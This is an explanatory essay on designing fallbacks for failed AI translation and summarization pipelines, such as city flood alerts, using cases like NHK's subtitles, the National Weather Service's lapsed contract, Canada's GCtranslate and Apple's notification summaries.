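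His first alternative is to spend the effort on making the main method more reliable. A service can also return an error and let the caller decide what to do, or it can send data out before anyone needs it. For example, Amazon's cloud machines receive their access credentials in advance, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so a fault in the delivery system does not stop the machines. Finally, a team can run both methods all the time and treat them as equals, which turns the fallback into failover.

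One outage cannot show that fallbacks usually do more harm than good. People don't write up the incidents that a fallback prevented, and Gabrielson doesn't count them. But the mechanism he describes is real, and it also occurs in systems much smaller than Amazon's. In Wei Wu's personal assistant, a text filter that replaced a failed model sent out leftover headings for weeks.

### When the substitute is the original text

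Showing readers the original avoids much of this. Amazon's fallback was dangerous because it sent the database work that it normally never received. The English bulletin is already in the pipeline when translation fails, and publishing it doesn't depend on a response from another service. Like Gabrielson's credentials, it is in place before anyone needs it. Gabrielson also asks why one does not use the substitute all the time. Here, the reason is that the English text is worse for most Vietnamese readers than a translation, though during an outage it is still better than publishing nothing.

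The question is harder to answer for the summary. If the officer opened every bulletin with three good sentences that included the shelter and the underpass, sending those alone would do almost no harm, and the city could stop using the summarization model in its evacuation alerts. An afternoon spent training the officer to write this way would be more useful than any fallback, because the city would no longer risk the model leaving out the deadline.

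Amazon's argument applies fully when the substitute is a person. Suppose the reply filter decides 90 of every 100 replies and passes the other ten to moderators. If the filter fails and the software sends the moderators every reply, their workload immediately grows tenfold. If they also take calls from residents, they will stop answering the phone, just as the warehouses stopped when the shop overwhelmed the database. The software should limit how many replies it sends to people and hold the rest.

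Bugs can also go unnoticed in the code that shows the original, because it rarely runs. The Vietnamese line meant to appear above the English text may never have reached the server. The software may put a 250-word bulletin into an alert with room for 40 words, cutting off the deadline. Occasionally running the fallback on live traffic would expose both faults.

None of this helps with the reply filter, since its originals are the unchecked replies that the city has already decided to hold.

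### What a second provider adds

Another company's model seems the most natural replacement, but its value depends on how often the two companies fail together. Suppose each is up 99.5% of the time, so each is down about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of the first company's outages also take down the second, both are down for nearly nine hours a year, about 40 times as long.

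The second provider still removes four-fifths of the downtime. A city that issues 36 bulletins a year would run into an outage about once every five or six years with one provider, and about once every 28 years with two that share a fifth of their outages. A second provider does little about serious errors in the Vietnamese alerts, which affect one alert in 200 and are as frequent as outages with one provider. Once the city has two providers, it should probably spend any further money on checking translations.

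Real uptime figures are less even than this. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists the uptime each provider reported for the 90 days to September 4, 2026. Anthropic reported 99.5% for its API, the interface that customers' software calls, and OpenAI reported 99.94% for its APIs. At those rates, both would be down at once for about a minute and a half a year if their outages were independent. Even if they were not, the overlap could not exceed OpenAI's total downtime, about five hours a year. Both companies average over many models and customers, so a particular city could see better or worse uptime.

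The evidence is mixed on whether providers' outages are independent. Up to August 2024, the status pages of OpenAI and Anthropic listed API outages on the same day no more often than chance would produce. But the Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, and it lasted about five and a half hours according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Two independent providers, each available 99.5% of the time, would take about 25 years to accumulate that much simultaneous downtime.

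On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within a few hours. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic's errors began at about 13:23 UTC, Grok's outage at 13:30 and OpenAI's problems shortly before 15:00. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* lists Grok's outage as the longest confirmed, at three hours and 37 minutes. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed its computing center in Memphis, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) quotes its apology to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic was plausibly one of these partners, since Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that it was paying $1.25 billion a month for a SpaceX data center, which is also in Memphis.

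No company has linked the two failures, although they came seven minutes apart, which would fit a common cause. Anthropic spoke only of an "infrastructure issue", and OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error. Notebookcheck found no support in Microsoft's public records for the popular explanation that a Microsoft data center region had failed. OpenAI's incident affected ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but the reports do not list its API, so a city that used that API as its second provider may have noticed nothing.

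Broader figures suggest that most trouble is still specific to one company. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarizes a report based on Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Across four AI services, days with more than ten times a service's usual number of reports rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. These figures measure complaints from a growing number of users, not downtime, but a second provider protects against a run of bad days at one company. The report also describes failures at cloud companies that spread to AI services, including one at Amazon in October 2025 that generated more than 315,000 reports in the United States.

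A customer can ask both vendors which cloud and network companies they rely on, but as Notebookcheck points out, such dependencies are almost impossible to see from outside and the answer may change. A small model on the city's own server shares fewer dependencies with either vendor, and it would keep working if the storm that floods the river also cuts the city's internet connection, making every outside vendor unreachable. The city would have to test it thoroughly in Vietnamese, because Oliveira found that small models tend to slip into English even when instructed not to.

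The software that switches between vendors can also fail. *FailureAtlas* (2026) classifies faults in gateways, the programs that sit between an application and several AI providers and route each request to one of them. Its main finding is that the most severe faults damage the text while passing every health check. The catalog is small, with two entries from the researchers' own stress tests and three from public bug reports, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Such faults are still a reason to run the city's checks on the text that comes out of the gateway, whichever vendor produced it.

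### Rules for stored copies

A stored translation needs no vendor, but readers can easily mistake it for a current one. Four rules prevent most of these mistakes.

The software should record which version of the source each stored text came from. When it saves a Vietnamese translation, it also saves a fingerprint of the English page, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. Before showing the translation, it computes the fingerprint of the current English page and compares it with the saved one. If they match, the translation is still as good as when the model made it.

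It also needs an age limit, because the facts can change while the text stays the same. A notice that says "the underpass is closed tonight" is false by the next evening. The limit should depend on the subject, from zero for an evacuation alert to perhaps an hour for a road closure and a month or more for a page about library cards.

The page should show the date and time of the source. If the label gives only the time of translation, the information in a translation made at 8 p.m. from the 4 p.m. bulletin looks four hours newer than it is.

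Finally, the software should withdraw the stored text when the source changes. For a news site, this matters most after a correction, since the old Spanish version would still contain the error. However, if the software withdrew the text after every change, fixing a typo in the English would remove a good translation in the middle of an outage. The city could compare the names and numbers in the old and new English texts, withdraw the translation at once if any differ, and otherwise keep it for a few hours with a note. This check would miss a change from "may return home" to "may not return home", so the city should withdraw any translation about safety as soon as its source changes.

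The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard web instruction called *stale-if-error* in 2010. It lets a cache keep showing an old copy of a page when its request for a new one fails. The server can state how many seconds the page stays fresh, and how many seconds after that the cache may still show it if a request fails. With 600 seconds for the first and 3,600 for the second, readers might see a copy up to 70 minutes old during an outage.

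The instruction takes effect only when the server reports an error. If the translation step returns an apology with a success code, the cache replaces the good copy with the apology. The city should check a new translation before it overwrites the old one. The instruction also does nothing when the English text changes, since a cache does not track which pages are translations of others. Networks like Cloudflare's keep copies of a page in many data centers, so withdrawing a translation means ordering all of them to delete it. Short freshness times help limit how long any missed copy stays in use.

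### Rules for placeholders

The message "Vietnamese translation pending" implies that a translation is in progress. If the request has failed and will not be retried, the message is false, and a resident may wait for a translation that is not coming.

Each placeholder should have an expiry time, an alarm and an owner, a named person who can get the real text produced. When the placeholder expires, the software replaces it with something already accurate, such as the English notice and a phone number. The alarm should depend on the age of the oldest placeholder on the site, not the number of placeholders, because one stuck for a week is a worse problem than ten that are a minute old. The software should also keep placeholders out of long-lived caches and out of the next AI step, which might translate "pending" and publish it as the real text.

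Newsrooms used placeholders long before they used AI. Reporters write "TK", for "to come", where a fact is missing, partly because the letters are easy to search for before publication. On the day of the September outages, Axios reported the story within the hour in *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). Eight minutes after publication, the description of the article's preview image, meant for people who cannot see the picture, still read "TK". The visible article looked finished, so an editor who glanced at the page would have found nothing wrong, but a program that searched every field would have found the placeholder.

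Temporary repairs can outlast their purpose in the same way. After the November 2025 outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including whether anyone had set up new services or vendor accounts "just for now" and whether there was a plan to undo them. The component in Wei Wu's assistant that ran unfiltered for five days shows why a fallback needs an expiry time too, even if the expiry only prompts somebody to renew it.

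### Putting them in order

Many people's instinct is to try the substitutes in order of quality, starting with whatever most resembles the normal output. This is often right for a news article. Most people read an article once, so a site can reasonably spend an hour trying to get a good translation before it settles for less.

An alert is different because the city can send a second one. Amazon describes proactive retry, which sends several copies of a request in parallel and uses the first answer. The city can do the same with two vendors at a trivial cost, since it has only 36 bulletins a year. If neither translation has passed the checks after 30 seconds, the template goes out in Vietnamese. Meanwhile, the software phones the translator, who adds the shelter and the underpass in a second message. If the template does not fit, the list gets the English text under its Vietnamese line. The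 whole sequence needs one time limit, set by the evacuation deadline, because waits that are each acceptable can add up to too long a delay.

Retrying is probably the best choice for a routine bulletin about permit deadlines, though it is the weakest for the evacuation alert. The city can show the English text with a note and retry the translation every half hour, since the outages in Wenbin Wu's registry averaged 3.6 hours. It brings in a translator only the next morning.

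Two or three substitutes per output are enough. A fifth would run only after four others had failed, and nobody would have seen it work for years. It matters more that the last substitute depends on nothing outside the city's control. For the Vietnamese alert, the last substitute is a line of text approved in advance by a translator, plus the English words the officer has just typed.

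## When translation fails

When its translation model fails, a pipeline can show the source text with a notice that translation is unavailable, an earlier human translation, a sentence translated in advance, or a version in a related language. It can also call a human translator. The best order for trying these options depends on the message, so an evacuation alert and a notice about library hours need different orders.

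### Five substitutes in two orders

The source text is free and immediately available, but much of its value depends on the notice above it. The notice should be in the reader's language and offer something the reader can do without English, such as calling a number where someone speaks Vietnamese. The English below it should be text rather than a picture of a flyer, because many phones and browsers can translate text on a page, often with a different company's model from the one that is down, but are less reliable with pictures.

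Earlier human translations are most useful when reused sentence by sentence. Translators store them in a translation memory, a database that pairs source sentences with their approved translations. Canada's federal Translation Bureau has used one since about 2000, according to a presentation at the Canada School of Public Service. When a new notice repeats an old sentence exactly, software can insert the old translation without an AI model. Near matches are dangerous. "Leave by 9 p.m." differs from "Leave by 10 p.m." by only one number, so a program that accepts near matches would rate last year's translation as excellent and send out the wrong hour.

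A human translator usually produces the best text but takes the longest. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* reports that professionals translated about 253 million words that year and that the Bureau had 683 translators at the end of it. That is roughly 225 words per translator per working hour. The true pace could be higher or lower, because the 683 include managers and people on leave, and contractors may have done some of the work. At 225 words an hour, the flood service's 26-word alert would take about seven minutes to translate and the full bulletin more than an hour, plus the time needed to reach a translator.

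| Order | Evacuation alert | Routine notice |
|---|---|---|
| First | Template in the reader's language | Earlier human translation, where the sentences match exactly |
| Second | English with a notice | English with a notice |
| Third | Human translator, in a follow-up message | Human translator, who replaces the English |
| Fourth | A second language the reader has chosen | A second language the reader has chosen |
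| Last | Earlier translation | Template |

Reusing an earlier translation is the last option for the alert because the facts are new each time. A template is the last option for routine notices because writing one for every subject takes more work than translating the notices as they come. A news site has fewer options because its articles seldom repeat a sentence. Most of its untranslated stories will run in the original language until an editor decides which ones to send to a translator.

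### A fallback language that software picks

Some large sites automatically substitute a related language when a translation is missing. Volunteers translate the buttons, menus and warnings in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, into hundreds of languages, many of them incompletely. When a message has not been translated, the software takes it from the next language in a fixed chain that always ends in English. Sicilian falls back to Italian, Javanese to Indonesian, Wolof to French, Greenlandic to Danish and Yiddish to Hebrew.

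Falling back from Sicilian to Italian is easy to defend because the two languages are closely related. Wolof and French are unrelated, but most schools in Senegal, where most Wolof speakers live, teach in French, so that fallback rests on a guess about the reader's education. Both reasons seem to apply to Haitian Creole, which falls back to French. Most Creole words come from French, and French is an official language of Haiti, yet only a minority of Haitians speak it well. If Yiddish falls back to modern Hebrew, a Yiddish speaker in New York may find English far easier to read. For years Ukrainian fell back to Russian, which most Ukrainian adults can read but many would not want to find on a Ukrainian page.

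A poor guess at a reader's second language matters little on a Wikipedia button, but in an alert it delays the reader by minutes. The chain assigns the same second language to everyone who shares a first language. Some people on the city's Vietnamese list, for example, may come from Vietnam's Chinese minority and read Chinese better than English. The city can ask subscribers when they sign up which language to send if Vietnamese is unavailable, and use English for anyone who doesn't answer.

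### Names that a model should not translate

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, offered AI subtitles on the live stream of its English-language international channel, using Google's translation service to turn the English subtitles into ten other languages. On February 10, 2025, during a report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States, some of the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, by their Chinese name, the "Diaoyu Islands". NHK ended the whole service that day and announced the decision two days later, according to a Japanese news agency report in the AI Incident Database.

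A viewer in China would have seen nothing odd in that subtitle, and quality estimation, which scores a translation against its source, might well have passed it. The error was political, so only a list of approved names that NHK had drawn up could have caught it. Many translation services accept such a glossary. Alternatively, the pipeline's code can replace each listed name with a marker before translation and insert the approved name afterward. This can produce bad grammar, but for a disputed territory that is a much smaller problem than the wrong name. Ukrainian, another of NHK's ten languages, changes the ending of many names according to their role in the sentence, so the inserted name won't always fit.

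NHK's response was much broader than the fault, since Ukrainian viewers lost their subtitles because of a Chinese place name. There is a case for it, because nobody can review live subtitles before they appear, and an editor who has just found one bad name doesn't know what the next will be. But the English subtitles were available as a fallback, and a separate switch for each language would have let NHK turn off Chinese first and check the others that night. According to the OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error*, a machine-written summary, NHK then considered building its own translation system.

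In January 2020, Facebook's English translation rendered the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, as "Mr Shithole" while he was visiting Myanmar. The error appeared in a statement about the visit on the page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader. Facebook told Reuters that its Burmese data did not contain Xi's name, so the system had guessed. Reuters found that similar Burmese words produced the same result.

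A model will produce something for almost any input, including a name that was not in its training data. Older software could fail more safely. Canada began translating weather alerts automatically in about 1977 with METEO, a system that had a small vocabulary and a grammar meant only for weather bulletins. When METEO could not analyze a sentence, it passed the sentence to a human translator. Developers who use a modern model have to build that step themselves. The flood service can do so fairly easily because English capitalizes most names. If the officer's bulletin contains a capitalized name that is not on the city's list, the software can copy the name unchanged into the translation and alert the translator. Facebook's task was harder because Burmese has no capital letters, but a filter for obscenities in the output would still have stopped that translation.

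### The right names in the wrong roles

In July 2025 the office of Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation read as though Siddaramaiah had died. His media adviser asked the company to suspend Kannada translation until it was reliable. Meta apologized and said it had fixed the problem.

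Neither a glossary nor name matching would have helped, because both names were in the translation. A better check is to have a second model answer "Who died?" from the Kannada post and again from the English version, and to hold the translation if the answers differ. That adds two model calls per post, which is expensive at Meta's scale, so the company could limit the check to posts that mention deaths, arrests or disasters. The second model may also misread the Kannada, particularly if it was trained on similar data. For the city the cost is trivial, and the question for every alert would be "Who has to leave, and by when?"

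Meta could also show the original post first, with a button to translate it. When the platform translates a post by default, the English appears under the politician's name and photograph, and readers naturally take the words as his. If they had to press a button, they would know that a machine had written the English. Many would never press it and would miss what ordinary posts say, so it makes sense to do this only where a mistake could start a rumor.

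### An outage with a date on it

The National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, used to translate by hand, which it called labor-intensive and unsustainable (O'Malley, 2025, *National Weather Service no longer translating products*). In late 2023 the AI company Lilt began doing the work. *US Weather Service Set to Halt Foreign-Language Forecasts* (2025) describes a five-year, $5.8 million contract covering some 30 cities and metropolitan areas. The contract was due for renewal every spring, and in 2025 it was not renewed in time.

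On April 1 the agency sent an administrative message, of a kind the public seldom sees, saying in one sentence that it had paused automated translation "until further notice" because of a contract lapse. The earth science magazine Eos (2025) found a banner on the agency's translation page warning that translated text "may be interrupted after 3/31/2025", and a statement on the same page that discontinuations "may occur without advance notice".

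People who relied on the translations got warnings in English instead. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that many warnings went out only in English during a week of flash floods in Louisiana, hail and heavy rain in Oklahoma and Texas, and tornadoes in nine states. Spanish speakers were probably better off than others. Slides from the National Weather Service (2024) list Spanish phone alerts, but nothing in Vietnamese, among the translations it produced before it used AI, so the Spanish alerts should not have depended on Lilt.

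The agency announced on April 24 that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to return by April 28. In early May the head of the program, Monica Bozeman, told Grist that staff were still restoring the last few sites. The interruption lasted 27 days on the official schedule and more than a month in some places. It nearly lasted much longer, since agency employees told PBS News that the agency would have to seek new bids if nobody signed within 30 days.

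In a letter, members of Congress wrote that local forecasters had to do the translation themselves, though few had the staff to do it quickly and accurately (Office of Rep. Barragán, 2025). They described a Spanish-speaking family in Mayfield, Kentucky, who ignored an English tornado alert in 2021 but took shelter when one arrived in Spanish, shortly before the tornado destroyed the upper floor of their home. They also asked whether the agency had a backup for the next lapse.

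The service is running again, but in January the GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found that its AI translations covered five languages, were not yet available nationwide, and had no plan setting out goals and resource needs. Without such a plan, a funded backup is unlikely. The National Weather Service describes the translation website as experimental. Work on quality has continued. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) describes dialect variants that forecasters can choose between and an automatic second check on every translation. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026), published in June, lists Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Samoan and French among the program's languages.

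Nothing broke in April 2025, so no software monitor would have raised an alarm, but officials knew the date of the outage a year ahead. It fell in spring, when the southern states get many of their worst tornadoes. A city that buys translation for floods should have the contract end in its dry season and put the end date into the same system that reports faults. A clause that keeps the service running for 60 days after expiry would leave time to negotiate the price. The city should also own its glossary and approved translations, so a new vendor can start from them.

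### Alerts that somebody has already translated

A translation stored on a phone remains available even if a translation contract lapses. In the United States, phone companies broadcast short messages called Wireless Emergency Alerts to every phone in an area. In October 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to require participating companies to support ready-made alerts in the 13 most common languages after English, including Vietnamese. The rule calls for phones to store the translations. When an official chooses a template, each phone displays it in the language its owner has set, if it has a version in that language. FCC staff approved the wording in January 2025.

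No phone company is legally required to support the templates in 2026. Companies have 30 months to comply after the order appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Even if the FCC had published the order immediately after approving it, the deadline would have been July 2027. Months after the approval, the FCC still had not published it, and a group of state attorneys general pressed the agency to do so. In August 2025 the FCC also opened a review of the whole alert system, which could change the rule before it takes effect. Meanwhile, according to the GAO, the weather service's phone alerts come in English and Spanish, while television and radio alerts are usually only in English. Grist names New York and Hawaii as exceptions among the states because they mandate statewide emergency translation.

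The city can write templates for its own alert list without the FCC's permission. A dozen sentences would cover most floods, including orders to evacuate, stay put, boil water or avoid a named road. Two translators can check them in an afternoon before a flood, but no one will have time during one.

The blanks in the sentences need as much care as the words around them. In Spanish, "before 10" is *antes de las 10*, but "before 1" is *antes de la 1*, so a template written for 10 p.m. is wrong at 1 a.m. and 1 p.m. Vietnamese adds a word for the part of the day, which differs between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. The city should generate every sentence with every hour and have the translator check the results, which come to a few hundred short lines.

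The most common mistake will probably be human. An officer in a hurry may pick the boil-water sentence instead of the evacuation order and send the wrong message in correct Vietnamese. Nobody in the control room can spot the mistake by looking at the Vietnamese, so the screen should show the English meaning of the chosen sentence, with its blanks filled in, and ask the officer to confirm it. A template also goes out of date when a shelter closes or a phone number changes, and the people who approved it may have left by then.

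### GCtranslate and the translators behind it

For most texts, a human translator is the best substitute, but only if enough translators are available. Canada is testing how few translators it needs. On June 10, 2025, the Translation Bureau launched GCtranslate, an AI tool trained on its own translators' work, in one department. The wider rollout began on April 30, 2026, and should reach the whole federal public service by March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). By the end of June 2026, 69 organizations could use the tool, and it had translated about 380 million words.

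The rules for GCtranslate are sensible on paper. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes it the default AI tool for routine internal text and requires a professional translator to review high-impact text, such as anything for the public or for ministers. Public Services and Procurement Canada's slide deck *GCtranslate* suggests asking whether an error could endanger health, lead to legal proceedings or damage the government's reputation. Informal emails and invitations to internal meetings can go through the tool, while contracts, web pages and safety advisories need a translator. Like the flood service, these rules sort documents by the harm an error could cause, which works even when the model is wrongly confident.

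The weak point is the review of everything else, which the policy notice strongly recommends without saying who should do it. The obvious reviewer is the employee who asked for the translation. About 70% of the tool's output goes from English into French. Many federal employees read French well, but those who most need the tool are the least able to check its output, which is how Swansea's road sign went wrong. The Logic describes a mistranslated sign in a Bureau deck, apparently from a security checkpoint, about what to do with keys, coins and smartphones. The same deck includes a machine error in which "bin" became *poubelle*, a garbage can. If the two examples belong together, the French sign told travelers to put their phones in a garbage can.

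On November 3, 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported a large number of errors in GCtranslate's first six months. If those months are counted from the launch, they ended before the general rollout, and the tool may have improved since. The total also means little without an error rate. The tool was handling about a million words a day in 2025, so even an excellent rate of one serious error per 100,000 words would produce ten a day.

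While the tool expands, the Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who retire or resign. The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that the Bureau's plan attributes the cuts to falling demand for traditional translation, as departments turn to free websites or buy their own AI tools. A spokesperson said that the final number could vary with demand and that the Bureau would keep enough staff to meet it. The accounts support the worry about money, since the revolving fund that pays for most of the Bureau's work took in $141.6 million last year and spent $146.3 million. An official tool that keeps data in Canada and uses government terminology is also surely better than thousands of employees pasting drafts into free websites.

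The Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), the union that opposes the plan, replies that more than 90% of federal translation goes from English into French, so French speakers bear any loss of quality. CAPE's *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025) puts the cut at nearly a quarter of the workforce and predicts that translators will have to work faster with fewer resources. Rebei's *Le français en paye le prix* (2026) reports that three unions and several opposition politicians protested together on Parliament Hill on October 20, 2026. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, accepts AI as useful but wants a qualified professional involved to avoid errors.

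The union's forecast about quality is hard to test from outside, but its staffing figures are easier to check. If 339 posts are a little under a quarter of the staff, the Bureau started with at least 1,350 people. In March 2026 it had 1,172, so more than half of the five-year reduction has already happened, unless the two figures count staff differently.

The number of words departments send on ordinary days is a poor guide to how many people a fallback needs. GCtranslate has handled about 1.4 million words per working day since its launch, and the Bureau's professionals handle about a million. If the tool failed and all its requests went to them, their workload would more than double at once. Most requests could wait, but if 3% could not, those would come to about 43,000 words a day, or full-time work for 25 of the 683 translators, which the Bureau could probably manage. If the rollout triples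 the tool's volume while the number of translators falls by a quarter, the same 3% would occupy 76 of about 510 translators, or one in seven.

Contractors could take some of this work, and the Bureau says it will keep using them. But in an outage that affects many organizations, other customers will be calling the same firms. The Bureau also can't choose which skills it loses through attrition, because that depends on when people retire.

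The same translators also assess the tool's output, revise its drafts on request, and produce the text that the government will use to retrain it. The Logic reports that the revisions add to their workload. With a smaller staff, fewer people are available to notice when the tool gets worse or to translate when it fails. The government could address this without reversing the whole plan. It could set a target for how many urgent words the Bureau must be able to translate in a day without GCtranslate, pay for that capacity whether or not departments use it, and switch the tool off for one morning a year to test whether the Bureau can meet the target.

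The flood service has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its Vietnamese translator handles 36 alerts a year at seven minutes each, which is about four hours of work. Few people would keep their evenings free for four hours' pay, so the city has to pay the translator to be on call.

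## When summarization fails

When a summarization model fails, readers usually still have the original in a language they know, whereas a translation outage leaves many readers with a text they cannot read. The software can easily show the original or its headline, so withholding a doubtful summary does little harm and the threshold for showing one can be strict. Suppose a news app rates the harm of a false summary at 50 and that of a plain list of headlines at 1, because the reader has to scroll a little. It should drop any summary with more than a 2% chance of error.

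### What to show instead

The best substitute for a failed summary is usually a short text that a person has already written, such as a headline, the subject line of an email or the abstract of a report. The opening of the original is the next best. Reporters put the main facts of a news story first, and for years researchers who built news summarizers struggled to beat a program that copied the first three sentences. Today's models do better, but copying cannot introduce an invented fact. Copying the opening works badly for a magazine feature that begins with an anecdote or a bulletin that begins by thanking volunteers.

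When summarization fails and the software shortens the original bulletin instead, it should cut only at the end of a sentence. If an officer writes "Leave by 10 p.m. if you live below Mill Road" and the software cuts after "10 p.m.", the alert becomes an order for the whole city to leave. If the first sentence does not fit, the software should show the headline, or a fixed line such as "New flood bulletin, tap to read" if there is no headline.

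A lock screen may not even have room for all the headlines, for instance when one app has sent a dozen alerts overnight. The phone can then show the newest headline in full, followed by "and 11 more".

Some originals are too long to replace a failed summary, such as a city's 400-page flood plan offered to a resident. The plan's table of contents, its own summary and a search box are all better fallbacks, but a doubtful AI summary is also worth more when the original is this long. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller and Pierri, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 900 people looked for facts in videos. An AI assistant raised accuracy by 27–35% when people had not viewed the relevant part of the video, and by 3–7% when they had. A second assistant, built to give false answers, lowered accuracy by up to 32%. If a right answer raises accuracy by about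 31% for people who have not seen the relevant part and a wrong one lowers it by 32%, an assistant helps them as long as it is right slightly more than half the time. For people who have seen it, a right answer adds only about 5%, so the assistant has to be right about 86% of the time. These break-even points are rough, because 32% was the largest drop and the first assistant presumably made mistakes too.

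During a live event, there is no complete original to fall back on. If the summarizer fails during a press conference about the river, the city can leave up the last good summary with its time, link to the live video, and have someone type a one-line update every ten minutes. Live summaries can also mislead, because a model may summarize "we will open the dam" before the speaker adds "unless the level drops".

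### When nobody kept the original

Summarization failures are worst when the original no longer exists. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose software transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and drafts medical notes from them, erased the recordings, citing data safety. Nabla built the software on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which sometimes inserts sentences that nobody spoke. A doctor who doubted a line in a note could check it against the transcript, but the transcript could itself contain invented sentences.

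An experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and keep notes as they go, gives some idea of how much keeping the original helps. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in an agent's stored notes and then asked it questions. Distorted notes raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, and by 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The result may not carry over directly to doctors, who remember some of their patients, but a doctor who sees thirty people a day will not remember a dosage for long.

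Hackers can steal a recording of a medical visit, courts can demand it, and some patients will say less if they know it exists. These are good reasons to delete it, but errors in the note are often discovered at the next appointment or the pharmacy. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the recording for a fixed period after the doctor signs the note, perhaps a month.

Medical tools still differ in practice. Abridge, a competitor of Nabla, lets a doctor select a passage in a note and go to the transcript and audio behind it. The clearest legal change is in California, which since January 2026 has required police departments that draft reports with AI to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. They must also keep a record of which footage the software used. These records make it possible to trace an error to the software or the officer, provided the department also keeps the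 footage.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple introduced notification summaries on its newest iPhones in late 2024. The feature condenses several notifications from one app into a single sentence (Tom's Guide, *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*). In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, Willison (2024) wrote that, as he understood it, the summaries came from a small model of about three billion parameters running on the phone. Such a model keeps working when a vendor's service is down, and people's messages stay on their phones. But nobody at Apple or at a news organization can see a bad summary before the reader does.

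In December 2024 the feature produced a false alert under the BBC's logo that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison also mentions a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which became "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts under the BBC logo. One, issued before the world darts final was played, was that Luke Littler had won it, and the other was that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. A check on names would have passed the alerts about Mangione, Netanyahu and Littler, because each named the right person. It could have caught the Nadal alert, because the BBC's story was about another tennis player, João Lucas Reis da Silva of Brazil.

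The BBC complained to Apple that month. According to the BBC's report, which Ammon News reprinted, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. The feature therefore failed open for weeks. The promised label was also a weak fallback, because a reader who learns that software wrote "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" still does not know whether that is true.

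Later in January, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, beginning with a test version of its phone software, iOS 18.3. This was a good fallback because readers got back headlines that editors had written to fit on a phone, and the only drawback was a longer list of notifications. But Apple shipped the suspension in a software update, so a phone whose owner put off updating presumably went on producing summaries. If phones had checked once a day for a setting that turned the feature off, Apple could have stopped the BBC summaries in December, within a day of the complaint, and decided about the rest later.

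Summaries stayed on for all other apps, with changes described in Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. Apple put the summaries in italics, warned people who turned the feature on that it was a beta and could give unexpected results, and let them switch it off for a single app from the lock screen. The switch is the most useful fallback of these, because readers can get the original notifications back as soon as the summaries start to look wrong.

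Apple's decision to single out news apps made sense, since a false headline reaches more people than a garbled group chat. But an app's category is a poor guide to how much harm its alerts can do. A city's flood app would probably be listed under weather or utilities, so a phone could still condense an evacuation alert that had passed all the city's checks. At least one of the control room's test phones should therefore have summaries turned on. If the summary omits the deadline, the city can shorten the alert or ask subscribers to turn off summaries for its app.

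Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends press freedom, argued in January 2025 that Apple should not bring back its news summaries while any risk of false headlines remained. No summarizer can meet that standard, and human headline writers don't meet it either. Apple restored the summaries that July in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users choose which categories to summarize, and that news summaries appear in italics with a note that Apple's AI wrote them. According to AppleInsider, only the news and entertainment option carried a warning, in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* confirms that the finished release kept the feature.

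This is a weaker fallback than the suspension. Opening every story to verify its summary takes longer than reading the headlines would have, so few people will do it. Apple announced controls for the phone's owner, but none for the news organization whose name appears above the text. Apple says it has improved the summaries, and it may well have, but at its scale even a small error rate produces many errors. If ten million phones each showed ten news summaries a day, and one in 10,000 were false, readers would see 10,000 false headlines a day.

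### Amazon's video recaps

Willison concluded from the Apple case that models should not summarize headlines without human review. That would rule out Apple's feature, because each phone summarizes its own owner's mix of alerts and no reviewer could read them all. Human review would have been much easier for Amazon's AI recaps of television series, since Amazon needed only one recap per season and thousands of people would watch it.

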